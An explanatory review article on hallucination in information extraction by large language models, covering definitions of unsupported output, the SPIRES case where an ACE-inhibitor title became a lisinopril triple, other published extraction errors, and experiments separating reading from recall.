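# Hallucination in information extraction by large language models: unsupported statements, over-specific substitutions and checking before storage

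## Extracting facts from text, and what counts as hallucination

Information extraction turns free text into structured records that a computer can search, count and compare. A hospital pharmacist might want every side effect that researchers have reported for a drug. A manufacturer might want the material and weight of each product in a catalogue. Such facts usually appear in sentences, and extraction puts them into database fields.

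Developers now often use large language models, the programs behind chatbots, to extract facts from a passage and write them out as records. Some records contain information that is not in the passage. Researchers call this hallucination, though they disagree on what the word covers.

### From a sentence to a stored statement

A medical paper might contain the sentence "High doses of a B vitamin caused nerve damage in some patients but did not cause hearing loss." The extractor first finds the entities, the things the sentence is about. Here they are "B vitamin", "nerve damage" and "hearing loss".

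Authors use different names for the same thing (one writes "nerve damage", another "neuropathy"), so the extractor next matches each name to an identifier in a database or an ontology, a step called entity linking. An ontology is a controlled vocabulary of concepts with links between broader and narrower ones. In an ontology of nutrients, for example, B6 and B12 would be listed under B vitamins. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025) illustrates such a chain with giraffe, ruminant, ungulate and mammal. Inference works only from the narrower concept to the broader one, so a report that a zoo bought a mammal isn't enough to conclude that it bought a giraffe. Entity linking can therefore add information without anyone noticing. If the closest entry for "nerve damage" is "peripheral neuropathy", which means damage to nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, linking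 to it makes the record narrower than the original sentence.

The extractor then names the relation between the entities. The result is a statement, or triple, with a subject, a relation and an object: (B vitamin, causes, nerve damage). The extractor should produce no "causes" triple for hearing loss, because that link is denied in the sentence.

A schema fixes the fields and relation types that a record must have. One source of relation types is the US National Library of Medicine's Unified Medical Language System, which defines 134 broad categories of entity and 54 relations, according to Jurafsky and Martin. One permitted combination is that a pharmacologic substance causes a pathologic function. The vitamin triple fits this well enough, but a bare triple has no place for "high doses" or "some patients", so those details are lost. In their textbook's own example, a sentence about using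 Doppler echocardiography to diagnose the narrowing of one particular artery in patients with type 2 diabetes becomes a triple in which the method diagnoses "acquired stenosis", with no mention of the artery or the diabetes. The triple is vaguer than the sentence, but a careful reader could still infer it from the sentence.

Last, the system stores the statement with an identifier for the source paper and, in carefully designed systems, an evidence span, which is the passage quoted as the basis for the statement. A database of such statements built for querying is called a knowledge base, or a knowledge graph if it stores them as linked entities.

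### Selecting words and writing them

Older extractors mostly selected words from the text. Some used handwritten patterns. A pattern built around "such as" can extract from the phrase "red algae, such as Gelidium" the fact that Gelidium is a kind of red alga. Others learned from labelled examples. Jurafsky and Martin describe the usual method, which is to find pairs of named entities, often within one sentence, and then classify each pair. TACRED, a dataset for training such classifiers, has 106,264 examples and 41 relation types, plus a "no relation" label that applies to about 80% of the examples. A classifier of this kind can make many mistakes, and may well connect the B vitamin to hearing loss, but it can only connect names that appear in the sentence, so it cannot produce "vitamin B12".

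A language model writes its output piece by piece and can use words that aren't in the passage unless developers restrict it. Hsu, Abou Baker and Handmann (2026), in *Enhancing Generative Information Extraction with Two-step Validation*, describe the field's resulting shift from classification to generation. They note that smaller models trained on labelled examples often score higher, at least in the comparisons they cite, which date from 2023 to 2025. But language models need fewer labelled examples, can use context from beyond a single sentence, and can extract attributes that a text only implies, which is hard to do by labelling words in the text. *Monitoring Transformative Technological Convergence Through LLM-Extracted Semantic Entity Triple Graphs* (2025) describes a project that extracts triples from patents and research papers, once with a conventional language-processing tool and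 once with a language model. The project gives the language model the full text to provide context, and the paper calls it critical to assess such models for hallucination before using them.

A model that can write down facts a text only implies can also write down facts that are absent from it. Alansari and Luqman (2025) note in their survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination*, that models fabricate less often when they must choose from a fixed list of options. A schema usually lists the allowed relations but often leaves the names of the entities open.

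### Output that contradicts the source, and output the source cannot confirm

The most common definition of hallucination is relative to the source text. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) distinguish two types. Intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when a summary dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 but the article says 2019. Extrinsic hallucination can be neither confirmed nor refuted from the source. Their example is a summary that says China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, when the article mentions trials but not China.

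The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" are slightly older, and their meaning has drifted. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, distinguished the two types by where the wrong material comes from. An intrinsic hallucination misuses terms from the document, and an extrinsic one brings in terms from outside. One of their intrinsic examples is "former London mayor Sadiq Khan", generated from an article that names Khan as a candidate and does not confirm that he ever held the office. Under Ji and colleagues' wording, this example could as easily count as extrinsic. Counts of the two types from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

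Under both definitions, a statement is not a hallucination if a reader can infer it from the source. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes a test for how much inference to allow. A statement passes if an ordinary hearer would agree, with some chosen level of confidence, with "According to P, [statement]", where P is the source passage. If a passage gives George Harrison's date of birth and an album's release date, the statement that he was 25 when it came out passes, because the hearer can work out his age. In a harder example, the passage gives the running times of three films, and the question is the total running time of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. The hearer can easily add the times but must already know that those three films make up the trilogy.

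That difficulty matters for over-specific substitution, in which a model replaces a general term with a narrower one that the source does not mention. For example, a text about a class of drugs might yield a statement about lisinopril alone. If the invented sentence had been about *every* B vitamin, a reader who knows that B12 is one of them could derive a statement about B12. But "a B vitamin" means only that some member of the family caused the damage, and knowledge about the family does not identify which one. Authors also write bare plurals, such as "B vitamins cause nerve damage", which allow either reading.

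### Support and truth

Other researchers use the word hallucination for falsehood. *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark of errors in summaries, distinguishes the two senses with a passage that says water has a smell. If a model summarises it with "water is odorless", the statement is true but is still a hallucination relative to the passage. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), the term began in machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text, and then spread to summarisation. It widened to cover factual error in general as models came to answer questions without any source. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) keeps both senses, calling departures from the input "faithfulness" hallucination and departures from the facts "factuality" hallucination.

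Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, would reserve the word "hallucination" for incorrect answers that a model gives without expressing any doubt. Under this definition, a true statement is never a hallucination, whatever source is attached to it. In their audit of 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error.

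For extraction, it is simpler to ask separately whether a statement is supported and whether it is true. A statement is supported if a careful reader could conclude it from the source text alone. All four combinations of answers are possible. Three of the examples below come from the vitamin sentence, and the fourth comes from the passage about water.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | (B vitamin, causes, nerve damage) | (water, has, smell): a faithful record of a mistaken passage |
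| **Unsupported** | (vitamin B6, causes, nerve damage): high doses of B6 do this, but the sentence does not mention B6 | (vitamin B12, causes, nerve damage): a lack of B12 harms nerves, but high doses are not known to |

An extractor has done its job in both cells of the top row, because the text supports the statement whether or not it is true. Rashkin and colleagues likewise leave the reliability of the source to a separate assessment. Nobody defends statements that are both unsupported and false (bottom right), but people disagree about whether unsupported statements that happen to be true (bottom left) count as hallucinations.

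### Unsupported but true

One view is that unsupported statements are useful recall. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) gives the example of a news article that refers only to "Mr Juncker". A summary by BART, a language model of the time, called him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The added first name and title are correct, and they help the reader. The researchers labelled 2,838 names, dates and numbers in 800 BART summaries. They found 441 true additions and 421 that they classed as non-factual, a class that included additions they could neither prove nor disprove online.

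Maynez and colleagues also defend true additions, because human writers routinely bring in background knowledge. But more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their sample were wrong. The two studies used different models and counted different things, so the gap between their results does not measure progress. Both sets of models are also long out of date.

The opposing view is that the record contains a false citation. A row in a knowledge base records both that vitamin B6 causes nerve damage and that this paper is evidence for it. Only the first claim is true. Liu and colleagues' formal definition shows why the second is easy to overlook. They classify each claim as true, false or unknown relative to a chosen reference, and count only the false ones as hallucination. With the paper as the reference, the claim about B6 is unknown and so isn't counted, but the claim about what the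 paper contains is false.

The false-citation view is the stronger one for a knowledge base. Juncker's title helps someone reading a summary to understand the news, but someone querying a knowledge base may want to know how much evidence there is. If ten papers on unspecified B vitamins each yield a statement about B6, the user finds ten studies of B6 where there may be none. More accurate recall does not fix this, because it moves statements from the bottom right cell to the bottom left, where a reviewer who knows the subject is less likely to notice a problem. Curators can still keep the B6 statement if they attribute it to something other than the paper.

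A citation can also be right by luck. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) describes how systems that fetch documents before answering (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG) can answer from what the model learned in training and attach an agreeing document afterwards. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, estimated how often this happens. They replaced a value in the fetched passages, typically a date, with a false one and asked the question again. If the model repeated the original value, they counted the answer as coming from memory. The share of such answers was between 1.2% and 15.7% across six small open models, and within one model family it tended to rise with model size. In the four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory still carried a citation. The stored record is sound as long as the passage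 agrees with what the model learned in training, but it can be wrong when a paper reports something new.

### Misreadings

Some unsupported statements involve no outside knowledge. An extractor may misread the relation in the vitamin sentence and store (B vitamin, treats, nerve damage). It may reverse the direction and store (nerve damage, causes, B vitamin), or miss the negation and store (B vitamin, causes, hearing loss). A schema that requires a substance as the subject of "causes" would reject the reversed triple, but the other two would pass. Classifiers that only choose among pairs of words can make all three mistakes.

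Misreadings of the source, such as a missed negation, also fit the definitions of hallucination. A missed negation contradicts the source, so it is intrinsic hallucination for Ji and colleagues, and it misuses the document's own terms, so it is also intrinsic for Maynez and colleagues. Huang and colleagues list wrong entities and wrong relations among their subtypes of factuality hallucination. It is still worth distinguishing misreadings from material that is not in the source, because the distinction concerns where the error came from. A program that searches the sentence for "B12" will not find it and can flag the error. The same program will find "B vitamin", "cause" and "hearing loss", so it will not catch the missed negation.

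Some answers scored as errors are supported by the text. Hsu and colleagues, scoring extraction from product descriptions, mark "wooden frame" as a wrong answer for a component, even though the description supports it, because the human annotator had split the phrase into "frame" as the component and "wood" as the material.

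## Reported cases: a drug class replaced by one drug, and other unsupported outputs

ACE inhibitors (angiotensin-converting enzyme inhibitors) are a class of drugs for high blood pressure that includes lisinopril, ramipril and perindopril. In a few patients they cause angio-oedema, a swelling beneath the skin that can block the airway. Caufield, Hegde and colleagues (2024), in *Structured Prompt Interrogation and Recursive Extraction of Semantics (SPIRES)*, describe SPIRES, an extraction system that turned a paper title about this side effect into a statement about lisinopril, which the title does not mention.

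### How a title about ACE inhibitors became a statement about lisinopril

SPIRES fills in a schema that its user has designed. It sends a language model a prompt that lists the schema's fields, followed by the text. For the recipe line "garlic powder (2 tablespoons)", the fields are a food item and an amount, and the model returns "garlic powder" and "2 tablespoons". An amount has its own parts, a number and a unit, so SPIRES sends "2 tablespoons" back to the model with a new prompt. It repeats this until it reaches fields that have no parts.

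The next step is entity linking, which SPIRES does by looking up each name in existing ontologies and databases instead of relying on the model. It then checks that the identifier comes from a vocabulary the schema allows. For example, it links "garlic powder" to an entry in FoodOn, an ontology of foods. Users can also convert the finished records into OWL, a logical language for ontologies, so that a program called a reasoner can check them for contradictions and derive new facts.

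The researchers also wrote a schema for chemicals and the diseases they cause. SPIRES wrongly extracted "Lisinopril INDUCES angio-oedema" from a title about angio-oedema in two patients on "long-term therapy with angiotensin-converting enzyme inhibitor".

Caufield and colleagues call this kind of result technically correct but still treat it as a hallucination, because the source text makes a less precise statement. Lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor, and other papers link it to angio-oedema, so the extracted statement is true but not supported by the text.

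The error occurred even though the prompts asked the model to extract only what was in the text and the researchers kept the default settings, which discourage inventive output. Such precautions can therefore fail, at least with the OpenAI models the team used, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. One case is not enough to estimate how often they fail. The researchers describe hallucinations as "generally infrequent" and attribute most errors to misread relations, but they give no count of either in their discussion.

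Why did lisinopril appear? The researchers presume that the model replaced the class with one of its members, and they say that it is unclear why it did so on this occasion. The published triple fits at least three explanations:

- The model added a familiar drug name from its background knowledge.
- The model found the name elsewhere in its input. In one of the set-ups that the team tested, the prompt contained a paper's abstract as well as its title, and the discussion of the lisinopril error quotes only the title.
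- The linking software introduced the name after the model had finished, by matching a phrase to the wrong identifier.

If the abstract names lisinopril, the paper supports the statement even though the title does not. But the researchers say the statement is not in "the original text", which is evidence that the abstract does not name the drug, if they meant the abstract too. The full prompt and the model's raw reply would show whether the second or third explanation is right. Testing the first would take more than one example, because a reply does not show where the model got a word.

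Caufield and colleagues advise careful validation of model output before it enters a knowledge base, until there are better ways to control such errors and to trace a statement to the text or to prior knowledge. *Large Language Models in Bio-Ontology Research* (Manda, 2025), which also reviews later tools, takes the similar view that models can scan papers and draft entries, but experts should decide what goes in. An expert who only looks up whether lisinopril causes angio-oedema will find that it does and approve the record. To notice the substitution, the expert has to compare the record with the paper.

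### When a claim about a class applies to one drug

The step from "an ACE inhibitor" to "lisinopril" fails for the same reason as the step from "a B vitamin" to "vitamin B12". In notation, let A(x) mean "x is an ACE inhibitor" and E(x) mean "x has caused angio-oedema in at least one patient". A report that lisinopril caused angio-oedema, combined with the fact that lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor, implies that some ACE inhibitor has caused it:

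E(lisinopril) and A(lisinopril) ⟹ ∃x (A(x) ∧ E(x))

The title of the two-patient report provides only the right-hand side, and the implication does not work in reverse.

Two case reports show how replacing a drug class with a single drug can fail. *Fatal outcome of late-onset angiotensin-converting enzyme inhibitor induced angioedema* (Jackeviciute, Pilvinis and Pilviniene, 2018) mentions only the class in its title, but according to the abstract the patient was an 89-year-old woman who had taken ramipril every day for five years. *Late-Onset Angiotensin-Converting Enzyme Inhibitor-Induced Angioedema in a General Practitioner's Practice* (Tirāne and Tirāns, 2026) also mentions only the class in its title, but its keywords include perindopril. If an extractor wrote "lisinopril" for either title, the resulting triple would be true, but its evidence would be a patient who had taken a different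 drug.

Suppose a system reads 100 titles of this kind and writes "lisinopril" for all of them, but lisinopril was the drug in only 40 of the cases. The database would then mislead anyone comparing ACE inhibitors, because it would attribute 60 reports about other ACE inhibitors to lisinopril.

Some sources do make claims about a whole class. *ACE inhibitor-induced angioedema. Incidence, prevention and management* (1998), a review of the evidence from 1980 to 1997, describes angio-oedema as an adverse effect of these drugs "irrespective of the chemical structure". If this means that every ACE inhibitor can cause it, the claim does apply to lisinopril:

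∀x (A(x) → E(x)) and A(lisinopril) ⟹ E(lisinopril)

If the review does not provide the second premise, that lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor, a drug ontology can. A database can therefore store the lisinopril statement as an inference from the review and the ontology together, but should not store it as something the review reports about lisinopril.

A bare plural, as in "ACE inhibitors cause angio-oedema", can mean "some" or "every", but it can also express a general tendency that allows exceptions, as in "birds fly". On this last reading, it is reasonable to expect lisinopril to cause angio-oedema, but the sentence does not establish that it does.

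*Angiotensin-Converting Enzyme Inhibitor-Induced Angioedema Following Long-Term Lisinopril Use*, a case report from 2025, describes a patient whose throat and tongue swelled after 16 years on lisinopril. If this report were the source, the triple that SPIRES extracted would be both true and supported, because the report names the drug.

| What the source means | What the database can store with the source as evidence | Status of (lisinopril, induces, angio-oedema) |
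|---|---|---|
| Some ACE inhibitor caused angio-oedema in two patients | A statement about one unidentified member of the class | Unsupported |
| Every ACE inhibitor can cause angio-oedema | A statement about all members of the class | Follows if an ontology lists lisinopril as an ACE inhibitor; both sources need a citation |
| ACE inhibitors in general tend to cause angio-oedema | A statement about the class that allows exceptions | A reasonable expectation, but not a conclusion |
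| Lisinopril caused angio-oedema in a patient | A statement about lisinopril | Supported |

A bare triple, (ACE inhibitor, induces, angio-oedema), does not distinguish between the meanings in the top three rows. A common way to relate two classes in OWL is to assert that every member of one has the relation to some member of the other. If a developer encodes the two-patient report this way, "some ACE inhibitor" becomes "every ACE inhibitor", and a reasoner will infer the same unsupported statement, that lisinopril causes angio-oedema, even if the model copied the class name correctly. Developers can avoid this by recording the report as a fact about one unidentified drug.

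Whether a claim is about "some" or "every" member of a class also determines which changes of wording are safe. If some ACE inhibitor caused angio-oedema, then some blood-pressure drug did, so an extractor can safely broaden the term, but narrowing it to lisinopril is an error. A claim about every ACE inhibitor can be narrowed to lisinopril but not broadened to all blood-pressure drugs. The same is true of denials. If no ACE inhibitor in a trial caused a rash, then lisinopril did not cause one in that trial, assuming it was among the drugs tested. But finding no rash with lisinopril does not show whether the other drugs cause one. An extractor therefore cannot avoid errors by always choosing the broader term.

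### Names and relations from outside the text

Researchers have published examples of several other kinds of unsupported output. They usually choose these examples to illustrate a type of error, so the examples show that it exists but not how common it is.

In some cases the model adds a name unrelated to any term in the sentence. *Text2KGBench* (Mihindukulasooriya, Tiwari and colleagues, 2023) tests how well models extract triples from single sentences using the relations in a small ontology. Its rules allow a system to extract what a sentence states or implies, but not information learned only in training. The paper lists several errors by Vicuna-13B, an early open model.

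One of the sentences was "Schreck was a founding member of the Sturmabteilung." Vicuna produced a triple in which Hermann Göring was a member of a political party called the Sturmabteilung. Göring did command the Sturmabteilung in 1923, but the sentence does not mention him. The relation is also wrong, because the Sturmabteilung was the Nazi party's paramilitary force, not a party. Lisinopril is at least a member of the class in the title, whereas Göring is a different person from Schreck. The triple also omits Schreck's founding membership, which is the only fact in the sentence.

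Another sentence was "American Born Chinese is a graphic novel by Gene Luen Yang." Vicuna extracted San Francisco as the place where the story is set, but neither the city nor any setting appears in the sentence. The prompts listed every relation in the relevant ontology, including those the sentence didn't express, so a model could fill in a value for each one.

Both errors look like background knowledge, but they could also have come from the prompt. Each prompt included a worked example that the software had selected for its similarity to the test sentence. For the sentence about Schreck, that example could easily have been about another member of the Sturmabteilung, in which case the model may have copied Göring's name from it. The published examples include only the sentence and the triple, not the rest of the prompt, so readers cannot check this.

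A relation can also come from outside the text even when both names are in it. Mihindukulasooriya and colleagues found such a case in the data they used to build their benchmark, which software had compiled by pairing Wikipedia sentences with facts from Wikidata, a public knowledge base. One sentence credits Dorkin and Chuck Sheetz with writing *Welcome to Eltingville*. The software paired it with the fact that Sheetz directed *Welcome to Eltingville*, because the sentence contained both Sheetz's name and the title. Sheetz did both, so the fact is true, but a reader could not learn it from that sentence. Automatic matching can therefore produce true but unsupported statements, as language models can.

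Other errors use only material from the text. Given a sentence about the awards the film *Aparajito* won at the Venice Film Festival, Vicuna extracted the festival as the award. Older extractors also make this kind of error.

### Expanded abbreviations and altered copies

Some changes to a name are harmless. When a sentence contained "NATO", the models sometimes wrote "North Atlantic Treaty Organization". The benchmark's automatic check searches for each name in the sentence and the ontology, so it counted the expansion as a hallucination. Mihindukulasooriya and colleagues regard these cases as false alarms. They are right about NATO, since almost any reader would expand it the same way.

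Medical abbreviations can be harder to judge. "MS" may stand for multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve. An expansion is supported if the text makes clear which one the author meant. Otherwise the model has guessed, and the stored record won't show that the abbreviation was ambiguous.

Models can also alter text that they only need to copy. Nagazumi, Moriya and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate SPARQL generation via in-context learning and schema-based query construction*, built a system for searching biological databases. A language model picks out the search terms from a user's question, and a conventional program turns them into a query. This is a very simple form of extraction, though from a question rather than a document. The researchers wrote their test questions using the databases' exact terms, so the model only had to copy them.

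It usually succeeded. In one failure, the question contained the reaction "angiotensin II + H2O = angiotensin-(1–7) + L-phenylalanine", and the model replaced "=" with "=>", so the search did not retrieve the right entry. In Rhea, the reaction database the question was about, an equals sign leaves the direction of a reaction open, while an arrow means that it runs from left to right. The added character therefore made the reaction more specific than the original, an error similar to the lisinopril one.

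Nagazumi and colleagues also report that the model extracted "breast cells" where the database term is "breast". This case is less certain to be a hallucination. The team's description of its test questions implies that the question said "breast", in which case the model added a word and changed the meaning from an organ to the cells in it. But the team suggests converting the terms in the question to standard names before extraction, which would make more sense if the question said "breast cells". In that case, the model copied the term correctly and the problem was a mismatch between the question and the database.

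### Wrong identifiers

A record can have the right name but the wrong identifier. To test what SPIRES's lookup step contributes, Caufield and colleagues asked models to supply identifiers without it. In the Gene Ontology, a vocabulary for what genes do, the correct identifier for "integrase activity" is GO:0008907. GPT-3.5 gave an identifier for each of 100 terms from this ontology, but only 3 were correct. When asked for identifiers from a mouse anatomy ontology, it repeatedly gave ones from a human anatomy ontology. GPT-4 refused to supply identifiers for the Gene Ontology or the mouse ontology, which leaves a gap in the record but adds nothing false. In some replies, it explained that it had no access to databases.

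The damage from a wrong identifier depends on whether it belongs to another term. If the identifier does not exist, a lookup will fail and the developer will find out. If it belongs to another term in the same ontology, the lookup will succeed. People who read the record will see the correct name, but programs that search by identifier will treat the record as a statement about the other term. The database may therefore hold an unsupported statement even when the paper fully supports the sentence that people read.

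### Lost conditions and negations

Leaving words out can also produce an unsupported statement. Caufield and colleagues gave SPIRES terms from Mondo, an ontology of diseases, and asked it to find the matching identifiers. With GPT-4, SPIRES shortened the term "UV-induced skin damage, susceptibility to" to "skin damage". Dropping "UV-induced" only makes the term broader, but dropping "susceptibility to" changes its meaning, because a person can be susceptible to skin damage and have healthy skin.

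A schema can reduce such losses by including fields for conditions. From a case report on long-term lithium therapy, SPIRES extracted the statement that lithium induces hypercalcemia (excess calcium in the blood) and recorded "chronic" as a qualifier of lithium. If a database keeps the triple but discards the qualifier, the statement is still true in the weak sense that lithium has caused hypercalcemia in someone. However, a reader could take it to apply to a short course of lithium, which the report does not support.

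Another of the team's examples comes from a study of cancer patients who received continuous infusions of the drug fluorouracil. The study's title refers to a temporary brain disorder caused by excess ammonia, and to dehydration and infection as complications. In the extracted record, fluorouracil induces "brain diseases", with the qualifier "transient". Caufield and colleagues present this as a successful extraction, and the study supports it as a claim about some patients. But the record replaces the specific disorder with a broad category and omits the infusions, dehydration and infection. Anyone who used it as a general warning about fluorouracil would be claiming more than the study did.

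Over-generalization is easy to miss because the vaguer statement is often true. In *Large Language Models, scientific knowledge and factuality*, Wysocka, Wysocki and colleagues (2023) scored truth and specificity separately. They asked models about chemical compounds and the fungi that produce them. Experts judged whether each answer was factually correct, and then whether it was as specific as the question required. The models answered from memory, with no source text, so the study did not measure whether a source supported the answers. Scoring truth and specificity separately would still be useful in extraction. The lisinopril statement and the fluorouracil record may both be true, but comparing them with their sources would show that the lisinopril statement is narrower than its source and the fluorouracil record is broader.

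A lost negation is more serious, because it reverses the meaning. SPIRES's schema for chemicals and diseases has a "NOT" qualifier for relations that the text denies, and Caufield and colleagues discarded every statement with this qualifier when they scored the system. But if the model fails to add the qualifier, the filter keeps the denied relation as a reported side effect.

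## Experiments that change the text: reading or recalling

Researchers can change the source text to find out whether a model reads a word there or recalls it from training. They can replace a well-known fact with a false one, as Abbas and colleagues did, and see which version the model gives. If they instead remove a fact that the schema has a field for, any value the model supplies for that field is unsupported.

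Such experiments can also help explain why unsupported statements occur. The model may draw on background knowledge instead of the text. "Lisinopril" appears so often near "ACE inhibitor" in training data that the model may write the drug's name when the text gives only the class. The schema may also require a value that the text does not give. The examples in a prompt may matter too, since a model given three worked examples with a single drug in each may output a single drug again.

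The last explanation, argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), is that training rewards a guess over a blank. Suppose a test gives one mark for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability p of being right scores p marks on average, so guessing is never worse than leaving a blank. If a wrong answer loses k marks, a guess scores p − k(1 − p) on average, and a blank is better when p is below k/(1 + k). With a penalty of one mark, the model should answer only if it is more likely than not to be right.

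| Explanation | What to change | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Background knowledge competes with the text | Replace familiar facts with false ones | Familiar facts reappear in the output |
| The schema asks for a value the text does not give | Make the field optional | Fewer invented values |
| Examples in the prompt suggest a kind of answer | Use different examples | The errors change with the examples |
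| Training rewards a guess over a blank | Allow a blank, or change the training | Some models guess even when a blank is allowed, and retraining reduces this |

An error can have more than one cause. A required field may lead a model to write a drug name at all, while background knowledge leads it to write lisinopril in particular.

### A simple model of copying and recall

A small calculation shows what competition between text and background knowledge would look like. Suppose that a paper says "a statin caused muscle pain in two patients". Statins are a class of cholesterol-lowering drugs, and atorvastatin is a very common one. Let C(w) be the probability of writing the word w if the model only copies, and B(w) the probability if it relies only on what it associates with statins and muscle pain. The model's actual output is a weighted mix of the two:

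P(w) = λC(w) + (1 − λ)B(w)

Here λ is the weight on copying, between 0 and 1. The numbers below are invented for illustration, with λ set to 0.9.

| Word | Copying, C | Background knowledge, B | Output, P |
|---|---|---|---|
| statin | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| atorvastatin | 0 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| simvastatin | 0 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| any other statin | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

If the model read 1,000 such papers, it would produce about 90 over-specific substitutions, and 60 of them would name atorvastatin. Atorvastatin already has the most genuine reports, so errors are hardest to notice there.

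This assumes that the program picks words at random in proportion to their probabilities. Developers who extract data often make it choose the most probable word every time. With λ at 0.9, that removes the error, because "statin" is always the most probable word. But "atorvastatin" becomes more probable than "statin" when 0.6(1 − λ) is greater than λ + 0.1(1 − λ), which happens when λ is below one third. The model would then write "atorvastatin" for all of these papers, and running it again would give the same wrong answer.

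If there were ten equally common statins instead of one dominant one, and each had a background probability of 0.09, none could overtake "statin" (0.1) at any value of λ. The calculation therefore predicts that consistent substitutions will occur mainly in classes with one very common member, and that they will disappear for an invented class, since the model has no members to recall.

### False statements and swapped names

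The most direct test of competition is to tell a model something false and then ask about it. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, did this with 31 open models, from the old GPT-2 to Qwen3 and Ministral-3. In a typical prompt, they stated that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. They built 47,299 such prompts, covering 218 countries, and smaller sets about athletes, books, companies and languages.

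On average, the models gave the memorised capital 30% of the time. They gave the memorised official language of a country 58% of the time, but the memorised headquarters of a company only 7% of the time. Part of that gap exists because a model cannot recall facts it never learned. The smaller models, for example, could not name the authors of the test books even without a false statement in the prompt.

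Larger models recalled more for all six kinds of fact, which is a reason not to expect the problem to go away as models grow. Size was far from the only influence, though. The further training that turns a raw model into an assistant raised recall of capitals by 41 percentage points in the Ministral-3 Instruct models and lowered it by 10 points in Qwen3. In 17 of the 31 models, recall was clearly more common for countries that people write about often, but the largest model tested, Qwen3-32B, did not show this pattern. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that a model trained on enough text may store even rare facts firmly.

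The wording of the prompt could matter more than any of this. In Qwen3-14B, replacing a plain question with a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" changed the rate of recall by 95 percentage points. So λ in the calculation above depends on the prompt as well as the model, and a rate measured with one prompt is weak evidence of the rate with another.

These figures probably overstate how often recall displaces the text in extraction, because the prompts contained an isolated sentence about London, whereas an extractor reads whole passages. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens (words or pieces of words) elaborating the same false claim, every model followed the text more often, with a median gain of 19 percentage points. The lower rates that Abbas and colleagues found with fetched passages fit this pattern.

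However, over-specific substitution differs from these tests in a way that could have the opposite effect. "London" contradicts what the model has learned about Poland, and that clash might make the model more likely to follow the text. There is no such clash with "an ACE inhibitor", which is consistent with what the model has learned about lisinopril. Results about contradictions therefore cannot show how models handle a text that is merely vaguer than what they have learned.

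Whether recall counts as an error also depends on the system's purpose. Answering "Warsaw" keeps a chatbot from repeating a falsehood, but an extractor that stores that answer has misreported its source. Liu and colleagues call the rule for settling such disagreements a conflict policy and argue that anyone who measures hallucination should state it. For extraction, the policy must be to follow the source text.

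Researchers ran similar tests on older extractors before language models took over the task. In *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?*, Wang, Hooi and colleagues (2023) took the test sentences from TACRED, a dataset of sentences with labelled relations, and replaced the people and organisations in them with others drawn at random from Wikipedia. The relation stayed the same, so a classifier that relied on the sentence should have given the same answer. The F1 score of LUKE, one of the best classifiers of the time, fell from 72.7 to 45.0, a drop of 38%. F1 combines precision (the share of extracted relations that are correct) and recall (here, the share of correct relations that are extracted).

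That drop describes a worst case. If a classifier still gave the right answer after a replacement, the researchers replaced the names again, up to 200 times. Suppose each replacement had a one in 500 chance of causing an error, independently of the others. After 200 replacements, about a third of the originally correct answers would have failed (1 − 0.998²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33). LUKE may therefore have been much less fragile in ordinary use than its score suggests.

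Wang and colleagues found better evidence of recall with a different check. They hid the sentence and left only the two names, and the classifiers still identified the correct relation for more than 70% of the test examples. A high score on such a dataset therefore does not show that a classifier has read the sentence. The errors that recall caused in these classifiers were wrong relations between names that did appear in the sentence.

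Some newer evidence gives more support to the view that models read the text. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026) tests whether eight language models recognise people, places and organisations in a sentence or have memorised which label goes with which name. It concludes that they do not rely on memorised labels. However, labelling "Inter" as an organisation is easier than the cases above, because the name is in the text and the model only has to classify it.

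### Documents about things that do not exist

A model given a false statement about Poland can still recall the answer it remembers. Invented material, which part of *Text2KGBench* also uses, mostly prevents this. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) started with 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten versions of each document by replacing the people, places, companies, dates and numbers with invented ones, and adjusted the answers to match. Rules kept each version coherent, so that, for example, the dead and injured still added up to the total number of casualties.

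The researchers tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several open models. The questions closest to extraction were those whose answer is stated outright in the document. On these, all nine models did worse when the document gave an invented name or number instead of the original answer, by between 1.9 and 9.3 percentage points. The drop was statistically significant for six models, not including Claude Sonnet 4.6. Over all question types, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, so its error rate rose by more than three quarters.

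The models' wrong answers about the invented documents were almost never the right answers about the real ones, as they often should have been if the models were answering from memory. On questions with a stated answer, at most 1% of the wrong answers matched the original fact, and on questions that required reasoning, between 1.0% and 3.2% did. Familiar content seems to make a text easier to read, and most of the errors on unfamiliar content are failures of reading. An extractor tested on well-known subjects may therefore do worse on a paper about a new compound.

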